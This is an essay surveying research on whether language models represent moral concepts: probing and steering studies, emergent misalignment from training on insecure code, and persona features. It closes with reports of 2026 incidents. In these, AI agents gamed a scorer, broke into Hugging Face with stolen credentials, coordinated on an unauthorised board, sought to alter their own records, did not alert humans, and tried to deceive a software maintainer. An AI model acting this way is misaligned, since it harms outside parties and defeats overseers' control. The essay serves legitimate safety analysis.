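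Liu and colleagues then trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with small random errors added during training so that the networks would learn to correct their own mistakes. The networks predicted orbits well, but what they encoded depended on how many past positions they received. When they received the last 100, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). When they received only the last two, the probe could read the force more accurately (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

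Two positions are enough to predict a planet's motion with Newton's laws, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. But the networks given more past positions predicted better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. In this case, training for accurate prediction favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

This is a more serious problem for the argument's second step than a badly encoded map, because better data and design would not necessarily remove it. Both descriptions are true of these orbits, but only Newton's could be used to predict what would happen if another star passed nearby. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based networks to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They also already knew Newton's law when they decided to restrict the network to recent positions. Researchers looking for an unknown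 law might not know which restriction to choose.

### The same picture from orderly and disorderly networks

A network may give the correct output for every possible input and still be poorly organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Picbreeder randomly changed the selected networks to produce the next generation.

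Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. The two skulls look identical. Each input is a point in the picture, so the researchers could also display the activity of every internal unit as a picture, and these pictures were very different in the two networks.

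In the bred network, the left and right halves matched from the early layers onwards, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most units showed irregular patches, and the halves didn't match until the final output. Changing a single connection in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the whole image.

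Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do work that one could do, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. If a medical system represented harm in this way, it might use one mechanism to judge harm from surgery and another to judge harm from psychiatric drugs. If doctors then corrected its decisions about surgery, its decisions about drugs might not change. This would also make the argument's fourth step less reliable, because training could attach the goal to only part of the concept.

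Kumar and colleagues have much less evidence about language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but it gave the wrong total every time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Larger models make fewer such mistakes. They reply that correct answers can hide disordered internal representations, as the copied skull does. If so, better answers can't refute their hypothesis, and researchers would have to examine the internals of large models to test it. The skull network also had only one picture to learn. A network that had to draw thousands of faces would gain more from representing symmetry once and reusing it.

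*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. Sheppard and colleagues add a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal activity, and they reward the first for being easy to compress. This made the internals of picture-drawing networks more regular. It also helped a transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. An ordinary transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the compressing network, the typical transformer needed about a twelfth as many steps to solve new examples. Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work.

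Some networks may not need this help. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) concludes that small transformers trained on artificial sequences with a known structure learn to represent the independent parts of that structure separately. In one experiment, keeping the parts separate required 10 dimensions, while tracking all their combinations required 242. The same numbers arise for five independent dials with three settings each. Specifying the probability of every combination takes 242 numbers, but specifying the probabilities for each dial separately takes only 10. When a world divides into independent parts, limited capacity strongly favors a network that represents them separately.

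### Larger models and reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer do better on some related tests. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can learn the layout of an unfamiliar set of states from a random walk through it, then use that layout in a new task. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 and versions of Gemini, did better than models with publicly available weights, especially when the states formed a simple line. None solved the task completely. They did better when told more about the layout, so part of their difficulty seems to have been working it out.

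*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) tested whether models could reach a goal in grids they could only partly see. On the medium-sized grid, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every trial. Only models trained to reason navigated well, though one of them, Qwen3-235B, never reached the goal despite being larger than GPT-OSS-120B.

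Written reasoning, which the taxi networks couldn't use, may let a model keep track of its position and check its plans. But a model can navigate well without an accurate internal map, as the taxi networks did. Outsiders can't probe the internal activity of closed models such as GPT-5, so they have to rely on behaviour. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better on both tests.

### How far the results extend to general systems

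These studies support the argument's first step, since all the networks learned to predict well. They weaken the second, that accurate prediction requires concepts that match the structure of the world. The taxi networks could predict turns without a coherent map, and the orbit networks could predict positions without Newton's law. These results are consistent with the theorems that capable agents need world models, because the theorems assume competence at a wide range of goals, and the networks trained on shortest routes could no longer navigate well after a few detours.

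Unlike a network trained on a single task, a general system has to predict physics lessons, engineering reports and arguments about spacecraft as well as orbits, and one concept of force would help with all of them. It can also learn the concept from people who have already discovered it. Training on random routes worked better than training on shortest ones, which suggests that this kind of variety helps. We therefore can't infer from a small orbit network that a large language model has no concept of gravity.

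However, a general system's training is broader in some areas than in others. Its training data may include hardly any examples of a situation that its own actions will create. Its concepts could be accurate where the data are varied but little better than the taxi networks' map elsewhere, and its score on familiar cases would not reveal the difference.

Moral concepts are harder to check. Researchers can compare a model's concept of good with people's judgements, but they have no known truth, such as the actual street layout of Manhattan, to check those judgements against.

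## Experiments on how language models represent good and bad

Researchers don't need to know the moral truth to study whether a language model shares people's concept of good, how finely it divides that concept, and whether the concept affects what the model does. They mostly do this by finding the concept in the model's internal activity, then changing that activity to see whether the model's behavior changes.

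### Reading and changing a concept

A language model processes text in layers, and its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. To find a direction for moral goodness, researchers can run the model on descriptions of good acts and of bad acts, subtract the average activity for the bad acts from the average for the good ones, and scale the result to length 1. The score of a new sentence is its activity, h, multiplied by this direction, v:

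score = v · h

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (4, 3) for good acts and (1, −1) for bad ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence with activity (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. This is a simple form of probing, the method researchers used to recover the Othello board. They can also train a probe to find the direction that best separates the two groups.

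Researchers test whether the model uses what a probe finds by changing the activity while the model runs, as they did with Othello. Steering adds a multiple of v. Adding 5v to (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which raises the score to 7. Ablation removes the part of the activity that lies along v, leaving (0.8, −0.6) and a score of 0. If the model's answers change as predicted, the direction probably helps produce them.

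A direction can also capture more than the researchers intended. If the descriptions of good acts were longer than the others, v would partly measure length. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that a direction computed from harmful and harmless answers may also reflect the answers' style or subject.

### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

People call deeds, sentences and watches "good" in different senses. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep these senses apart. They wrote 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost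 uncorrelated (0.05).

In many openly available models, moral and grammar ratings were much more closely related. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, and 0.40 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their moral ratings were accurate. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and hardly depended on grammar, but its grammar ratings depended on morality. For grammar, it gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

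A second set of sentences mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and varied its price. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and only about 0.3 with the object's price. This comparison is weaker than the one for grammar, because Cho and colleagues compared the models with shop prices, not people's estimates. People, too, might undervalue a clock mentioned in a story about fake medicine.

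Cho and colleagues did not find this confusion in large closed models, although a smaller one, GPT-5.4 nano, still mixed morality with price (0.46). The number of parameters did not predict how confused a model would be. The correlation between morality and grammar remained at 0.40 when the researchers used sentences to which the model assigned about equal probability, so the models were not simply giving low ratings to unusual sentences.

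They then reversed the models' moral component while the models rated grammar and price. They did this by subtracting the component twice, because ordinary ablation, which subtracts it once, had not worked reliably in earlier checks. In the two-number example, this would turn the score of 2 into −2. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the layer where the method worked best. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgements. But the reversal also reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, so it would be useful only for tasks that need no moral judgement.

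Cho and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the many uses of words such as "good" in ordinary text. They found similar overlaps inside models trained only to predict text, which supports this explanation. A health service's system with this fault might rate a clinical report as badly written because it described negligence.

### How finely models separate moral concepts

Psychologists disagree about whether people judge morality on one scale or several. Moral Foundations Theory proposes several foundations, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, while a rival theory reduces most moral judgements to harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for these five foundations in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair included a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version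 of it further trained to follow instructions.

The researchers used about 200 short scenarios to find a direction for each foundation, then used it to score Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation tended to score higher on its direction than comparison posts. In the weakest cases, a post about the foundation outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. These models had received no training in good conduct, so they must have learned the distinctions by predicting text.

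Training models to follow instructions sharpened the care direction in one of Meta's Llama models but blurred all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B. In 68 of 70 cases, steering models along the directions changed their answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering also changed their political answers in the way psychologists would expect from people, among whom valuing loyalty, authority and sanctity tends to go with conservatism. The directions therefore affect what models write about morality, but answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how well a model would treat a patient.

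Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured how closely such directions are related in three open models from the research institute Ai2, adding a sixth foundation, liberty. Each probe was trained to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones with similar length, structure and topic. Unrelated directions have a cosine similarity of about 0. In the smallest model, the average was 0.26 among the six moral directions and 0.013 among those for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic, so the moral foundations were distinct but had something in common.

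This fits Yu and colleagues' results. They found each direction by comparing one moral foundation with the others or with breaches of social convention, which would subtract much of what moral scenarios have in common, whereas comparing moral sentences with neutral ones keeps it.

That common part may not be a concept of good. Reblitz-Richardson's probes distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, so the common part may indicate only that a sentence is about morality, not which side is right. It may even be a response to emotion, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional. Reblitz-Richardson describes an experiment that could test this but has not run it.

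The foundations also aren't the main way these models organise moral text. When Reblitz-Richardson had a program sort a model's activity into groups without using the labels, the groups scored at most 0.032 for agreement with the foundations, where 1 is a perfect match.

Shared foundations may also reveal little about hard cases. In one of the study's dilemmas, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. On average, the two foundations in conflict accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for two unrelated foundations. Some of the remainder probably reflects the dilemmas' storytelling style, but knowing how a model represents care and authority separately would still tell us little about how it represents a conflict between them.

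Most of this structure appears early in training. Reblitz-Richardson examined 37 saved versions of the smallest model. At the start, the probes were no better than chance, and the average similarity between their directions was 0.06. By 5,000 training steps, the probes were 97% accurate and the similarity had reached 0.34. It then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, as the foundations became slightly more distinct. A model therefore has broad moral concepts long before anyone trains it to behave well, and davidad's optimism about language models depends on this.

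### From insecure code to praise for dictators

A model may have moral concepts before that training begins, but the training may not tie its conduct to them. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that narrow training can change a model's conduct broadly. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

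The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the requests presented as educational.

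In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They also produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

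They compared the model's activity before and after this training using a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bangachev and colleagues used on embeddings. From the 2.1 million entries in its dictionary, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tried steering with each one. The entry with the strongest control over harmful answers was active, in ordinary text, mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and steering away from it suppressed them in the retrained models. Several other influential entries were active on sarcasm or satire.

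Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, or personas, while it learns to predict text. Imitating a malicious or sarcastic character is an easy way to produce bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, and the model also picks up the character's other behaviour. As evidence, they found that reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned another persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

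Later studies of open models found similar features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four models with single dictionary entries and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential entries and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

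Nadaf looked for a malicious persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. Nadaf found much the same pattern of differences across four unrelated topics.

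Removing this pattern throughout harmful training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the harmful pattern to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the pattern can cause harmful answers, but weaker evidence that it explains how they spread, because removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on.

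### Replications with mixed results

Emergent misalignment is real but depends on the details of training. When Nadaf trained Qwen on Betley and colleagues' two sets of insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the ordinary version and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. If anything, this is the reverse of the original result. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six small models became significantly misaligned after harmful training, at a rate of 18%, and attributes the low rates to ordinary conversations in the training data.

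*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examines the effect of how much of a network can change during training. Researchers often train a small add-on to a model and leave the model's own parameters fixed. Small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models made them broadly misaligned, but the effect shrank almost to zero as the add-ons became larger, and training the whole network did not make the models broadly misaligned. One possible explanation is that a small add-on can't implement a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses a malicious persona that the model already has.

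The evidence that a few good examples can reverse misalignment also has problems. Wang and colleagues reversed almost all of the misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but much of this effect depended on differences in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly.

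### A concept of bad or a bad character

Cho and colleagues suggest a different explanation for emergent misalignment. If a model already represents different kinds of badness in similar ways, training it to behave badly in one way may make it more likely to behave badly in others. On this view, a general concept of good and bad drives much of the model's behaviour.

The best evidence for this view comes from training that involves nothing immoral. Models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the direction this training produced with the direction from training on bad medical advice and found a cosine similarity of 0.80. A model that mixes different kinds of good might well treat bad taste and bad advice as similar. But a character who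 enjoys bad music might also enjoy giving bad advice, so the result also fits Wang and colleagues' explanation.

The result with the educational code also fits both explanations. A person who gives flawed code to a student who asked for it is not malicious, which fits the idea that the model learns a character. Giving the student that code is also not a bad act, so we would expect the same result if the model relied on a general concept of good and bad.

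A single scale of good and bad doesn't explain as well why different training produces different faults. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and an entry for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. This suggests that the models draw on a mixture of characters. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training a model explicitly to play a character also produced misalignment that was stronger and transferred more widely than the misalignment from training on incorrect answers.

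Li and colleagues reject both explanations in their general form. They trained six models on harmful data and tested them on 822 questions. The closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representations, the more harmful the retrained model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. However, they averaged the answers in small groups and reported the best layer for each model, and both choices make a correlation look stronger.

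They also found that misaligned models do not always share a direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had pushed the model along a single scale of good and bad, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

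Their case against an evil persona is weaker. When they instructed four models without harmful training to act evil, on average the harmfulness of the answers did not depend on distance. But the results varied greatly between models, and in one the correlation (−0.66) was about the same as after harmful training (−0.65). The persona explanation could also still hold if a model adopts a character more fully in situations that resemble its training.

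On balance, the evidence favours the idea that models learn several characters, which different situations bring out to different degrees, over the idea that they learn a single scale of good and bad. The two explanations are compatible, though, because a model playing a villain needs a concept of what is bad to choose it. Such a model might keep the moral concepts it already had and use them to pick the harmful answer, much as the insurer's model uses an accurate concept of health to decide whom to refuse.

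This complicates the argument's fourth step, that training attaches goals to concepts the system already has. Training does seem able to use what a model already represents, as Wentworth hoped, and narrow training can have wide effects. But it may pick out a kind of speaker, such as a careless adviser or a conscientious one, whose goals need not follow the model's best concept of good. If a health service rewarded its system for reassuring patients, it might strengthen the system's tendency to speak like a caring doctor or like a smooth salesman, since both would say many of the same things.

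### Whether models come to prefer the same things

If more capable models were converging on one concept of good, their preferences might become more consistent and more alike. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested this by asking many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looking for a utility function that would account for each model's choices. Such a function can fit well only if the choices are consistent. For example, a model that prefers curing a patient to receiving money, and money to a day's rest, should also prefer the cure to the rest.

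Larger and more capable models made more consistent choices, and their utility functions were more similar to one another. We would expect this similarity if intelligence led to shared values, but also if the developers of large models used much the same text and similar training methods. The shared preferences were not always good. For example, some models valued AI systems more than people.

Such answers may also not reveal stable preferences, because a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. Li and colleagues added a few random symbols to the end of eight questions, which left their meaning unchanged. The average harmfulness of a retrained model's answers to the same question then varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. These models had received deliberately harmful training, so ordinary models may be steadier. Still, a utility function fitted to answers under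 one wording might not describe the model's choices under another, or how it behaves when it isn't asked to choose.

### People's judgements as the standard

These experiments leave little doubt that language models learn a good deal about what people call good. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model by current standards, rated simple acts almost exactly as people did. But these were easy cases, such as selling fake cancer drugs, which hardly anyone approves of. The models might match people much less well on questions that people disagree about, such as the value of an extra month of life.

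The experiments can't show whether people's judgments of good and bad are right, because they use those judgments as the standard. Cho and colleagues compared the models' moral ratings with the average ratings of native English speakers. Yu and colleagues relied on people's labels, and most researchers who study emergent misalignment use other language models as judges, with criteria that people wrote. In a slave-owning society, a model that understood what was wrong with slavery could have scored poorly in the same experiments.

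Researchers can detect some moral mistakes without knowing the moral truth. Grammatical errors in a description of a killing don't affect whether the killing was wrong, so a model whose verdict depended on them would be mistaken under any moral theory. In the models that Cho and colleagues studied in detail, the moral ratings passed this test. But two models could pass it equally well even if one condemned every lie told out of kindness and the other approved of them all.

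## What deployed systems know to be right and what they do

Cho and colleagues found that language models rate simple acts much as people do. In a dialogue with Alfour, davidad makes the stronger claim that, somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping a natural abstraction of good. He thinks most people have not yet grasped it, and he does not claim to have fully grasped it himself.

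### How a model might learn what is good

davidad has changed his mind about this twice. Until about 2012, he believed that a mind better than people at every kind of thinking would also be morally better. AlphaZero and similar systems then convinced him that strategic ability and moral ability can develop separately. He still thinks they can. But he now believes that the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations. A system that does this will learn and correct the concept of good along with the rest.

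This reasoning doesn't cover systems trained without human writing, such as AlphaZero. In his conversation with Vals, davidad adds that if developers had to train a language model from scratch using only rewards, it would be almost impossible to design rewards that led to good values. But developers also use rewards in the later training of today's language models, so the exception applies to these models to the extent that their conduct comes from that training.

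davidad is more cautious about how models behave. He distinguishes between learning the concept of good, acting on it by default, and acting on it robustly, even when someone is trying to make the model misbehave. He compares current models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. He concedes to Alfour that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users. He blames this partly on the hostile instructions that companies give models before a conversation starts, and partly on training for coding tasks, which has rewarded cheating.

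Both explanations may be correct, but the second is a problem for the argument's fourth step. If training can teach a model to cheat even though it has an excellent concept of good, then training won't necessarily tie the model's goals to that concept.

davidad bases his confidence mainly on long conversations with models. He thinks question-and-answer tests can't measure a model's grasp of good at all, but that people with more than 1,000 hours' experience of talking to models can judge a new one fairly well in about two hours. He also cites emergent misalignment as a sign that models generalise moral concepts broadly. Finally, he notes that Opus 4.5, which he believes learned more from feedback given by AI systems, seems closer to good than OpenAI's o3, whose training relied more on rewards for verifiably correct answers. But two models from different companies differ in many other ways,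 so this comparison reveals little about the cause.

### Alfour's replies

Alfour denies that people or models have found any such concept. He thinks our moral judgements work fairly well close to everyday experience and fail badly beyond it. If someone had discovered what good is, we should be able to say which constitutions are better, how to settle disputes over abortion and embryo selection, and what a being with power over everyone else should do. He doesn't think models are helping much with any of these.

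davidad tried to answer some of these questions. On abortion, he suggested that a fetus has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once it could survive outside the womb. Alfour objected that many people see moral weight from the beginning, and that survival is an odd place to draw the line because newborn babies can't survive without care either. davidad then agreed that early abortion is not morally neutral, though he still thought the technology for keeping a fetus alive matters. Their disagreement doesn't show that the question has no answer, but it does show that davidad's understanding of good was not enough to settle it.

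davidad compares morality to integration, the branch of calculus used to find areas and volumes. People knew how to find the area of a circle centuries before anyone formally defined an integral, and he thinks moral advances such as the rule of law may be early results of the same kind. Alfour answers that if morality were like integration, we would by now have an agreed definition and standard methods for solving whole classes of moral problems. He treats our failure to find them as evidence, much as mathematicians learn something from a conjecture that nobody has managed to prove.

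This is a good argument against the idea that people have found a natural concept of good. It is weaker against davidad's claim about models, because he allows that the concept may be somewhat beyond human understanding. But the further the concept is beyond our understanding, the harder it is for anyone to check that a model has it.

Alfour also distrusts the conversations davidad relies on. He argues that people adapt to anything they spend a long time with, so their associations, tastes and sense of whose opinion matters change. A model also adapts to its user, and its answers can vary greatly with the wording of a question. People who get nothing intelligible from models stop using them, so the most experienced users are not representative. davidad accepts part of this. He says he would have avoided language models if his only concern had been protecting his own judgement, and he wants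 some people to remain uninfluenced by them.

In the comments on the dialogue, Alfour suggests a test of whether a model understands what lying is, in which the user objects every time they catch it in a lie. If the lies become subtler until the user stops finding them, the user may have reached the limit of their ability to detect lies. But if the model stops lying after one or two objections, without moving on to subtler lies, it has probably understood. davidad reports that he still encounters subtle deceptions every day, which is not encouraging by Alfour's test. He attributes the deceptions to flawed reward training and believes he can see a more truthful tendency underneath.

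### What would change their minds

Alfour lists several developments that would persuade him. People would reliably solve coordination problems, such as the failings of current voting systems, and work out how to raise and educate children well. Lasting disputes, such as those over euthanasia and prison, would have solutions that became common knowledge. Someone would divide morality into parts in a way that cleared up much of our confusion and made sense to most moral experts. Alfour would not count solutions that spread only because models had talked many people into them.

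Some of these tests measure more than moral understanding. For example, a model might know which voting system a country should adopt but be unable to persuade its parliament to adopt it.

davidad predicts that confusion about morality, including the classic dilemmas, will have largely cleared up by 2032. He says that he changes his beliefs fairly quickly when they conflict with what he observes, but he doesn't name an observation that would make him abandon this one. If the prediction fails, that should count against him. If it succeeds, the result will be harder to interpret, because people who have talked to similar models for years might come to agree whether or not the models are right.

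Two incidents in July 2026 already provide some evidence about whether models act on the moral judgements they express.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can use tools and work through a long task on its own. These agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment OpenAI designed to isolate them from the internet and one another. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test.

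OpenAI allowed two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including the reasoning they wrote before acting. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

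About 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but was running without its usual cybersecurity filters. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a model that was never deployed.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. The agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as trying to help other agents.

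The agents often recognised that they didn't have permission for the attack. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of 10 to 30 records, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

Ethical concerns did sometimes change the agents' behavior. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because the ethical risk was too great, but it went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and it was never sent. The agent that vetoed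 it was apparently the one that had found the stolen credentials and made the first breakthrough in the attack.

The agents almost never considered telling a person what was happening. A search of all the records found between three and six cases in which an agent thought about it, and none of those agents did it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

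### Wrong beliefs, wrong concepts and missing motives

The agents had at least one important false belief. They had already found a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting those answers. If they had known this, most would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could still have cheated, and more efficiently. Correcting the belief would have prevented much of the harm without making the agents' goals any better.

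Some agents may have had the wrong concept of permission. They asked for consent on the message board, waited for objections and accepted assignments from one another. One agent, worried about an exposed security key, posted a warning on the board instead of alerting a person. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, so they may have taken these messages as legitimate instructions. Such an agent might treat "permitted" as roughly "no other agent has objected", much as the faulty health system treated "healthy" as "no open diagnosis".

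This can't explain the agents that continued after writing that the user had authorised only the test target. They had the ordinary concept of permission and applied it correctly. These are the clearest cases in which knowing that an action wasn't permitted did not motivate an agent to stop. A hospital's AI system with the same fault might write that it has no right to alter another hospital's records, then alter them because it can't otherwise meet its own target.

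The agents appear to have had some moral motives. Some ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, so that other agents could learn from the result. One was reluctant to give up its remaining time but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. The agents showed much more concern for one another than for Hugging Face. It is unclear from the records whether their concept of fairness covered only their peers, or whether they understood that Hugging Face's interests mattered too but cared less about them.

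Deception is similarly hard to interpret. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about deceiving people. They may have seen an important moral difference between the two, or they may have had no need to deceive people.

OpenAI's account suggests where some of these motives came from. The research model was in training while agents were already using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. If agents that did so completed more tasks, training would have rewarded this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the model's training, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the role of training among the questions METR wants independent researchers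 to examine. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### The UK government's tests

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI figures quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These totals don't show that Mythos 5 is more likely to act this way, because they don't account for how many runs each model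 had.

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to persuade its maintainer to accept it. According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, the agents' attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI also found "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" (quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*).

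AISI is uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of a simulated exercise, it had a false belief, and correcting that belief might have stopped it. If it knew the maintainer was real, it either lacked the motive to leave them alone or had a concept of the task that permitted deceiving outsiders. The Hugging Face case is somewhat clearer, because at least some of those agents described the company's security breach, or the researcher they might have emailed, as real.

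davidad can accept both incidents without giving up his main claim, since he never said that models act on their concept of good robustly. The agents that refused or objected even provide some support for it. But his explanation is hard to test, because it attributes good conduct to the concept and bad conduct to training or instructions. To make it testable, he would have to say in advance under which conditions a model that has grasped the concept should behave well.

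The Hugging Face incident weakens one of davidad's reasons for optimism. When Alfour warned about giving Claude a great deal of power, davidad replied that millions of copies exist and none has much advantage over the others. Alfour still expected a society of a million copies to lie to him. The agents at OpenAI formed a small society of this kind, and most helped one another do something that many of them had recognised as wrong. They were not copies of Claude, which davidad regards more highly than at least some of OpenAI's models. But Anthropic also makes Mythos 5, so AISI's results make it harder to treat such behaviour as limited to OpenAI's models.

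### The limits of observation

We can't use these incidents to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. We know about them because something went wrong and someone noticed, so undetected incidents, which could include the most skilful deceptions, are missing. The incidents also happened in tests that removed some of the usual safeguards, and many of the agents at OpenAI had impossible tasks. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators' records came mainly from the small share that found the message board, so they probably leave out agents that decided early on not to cheat. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

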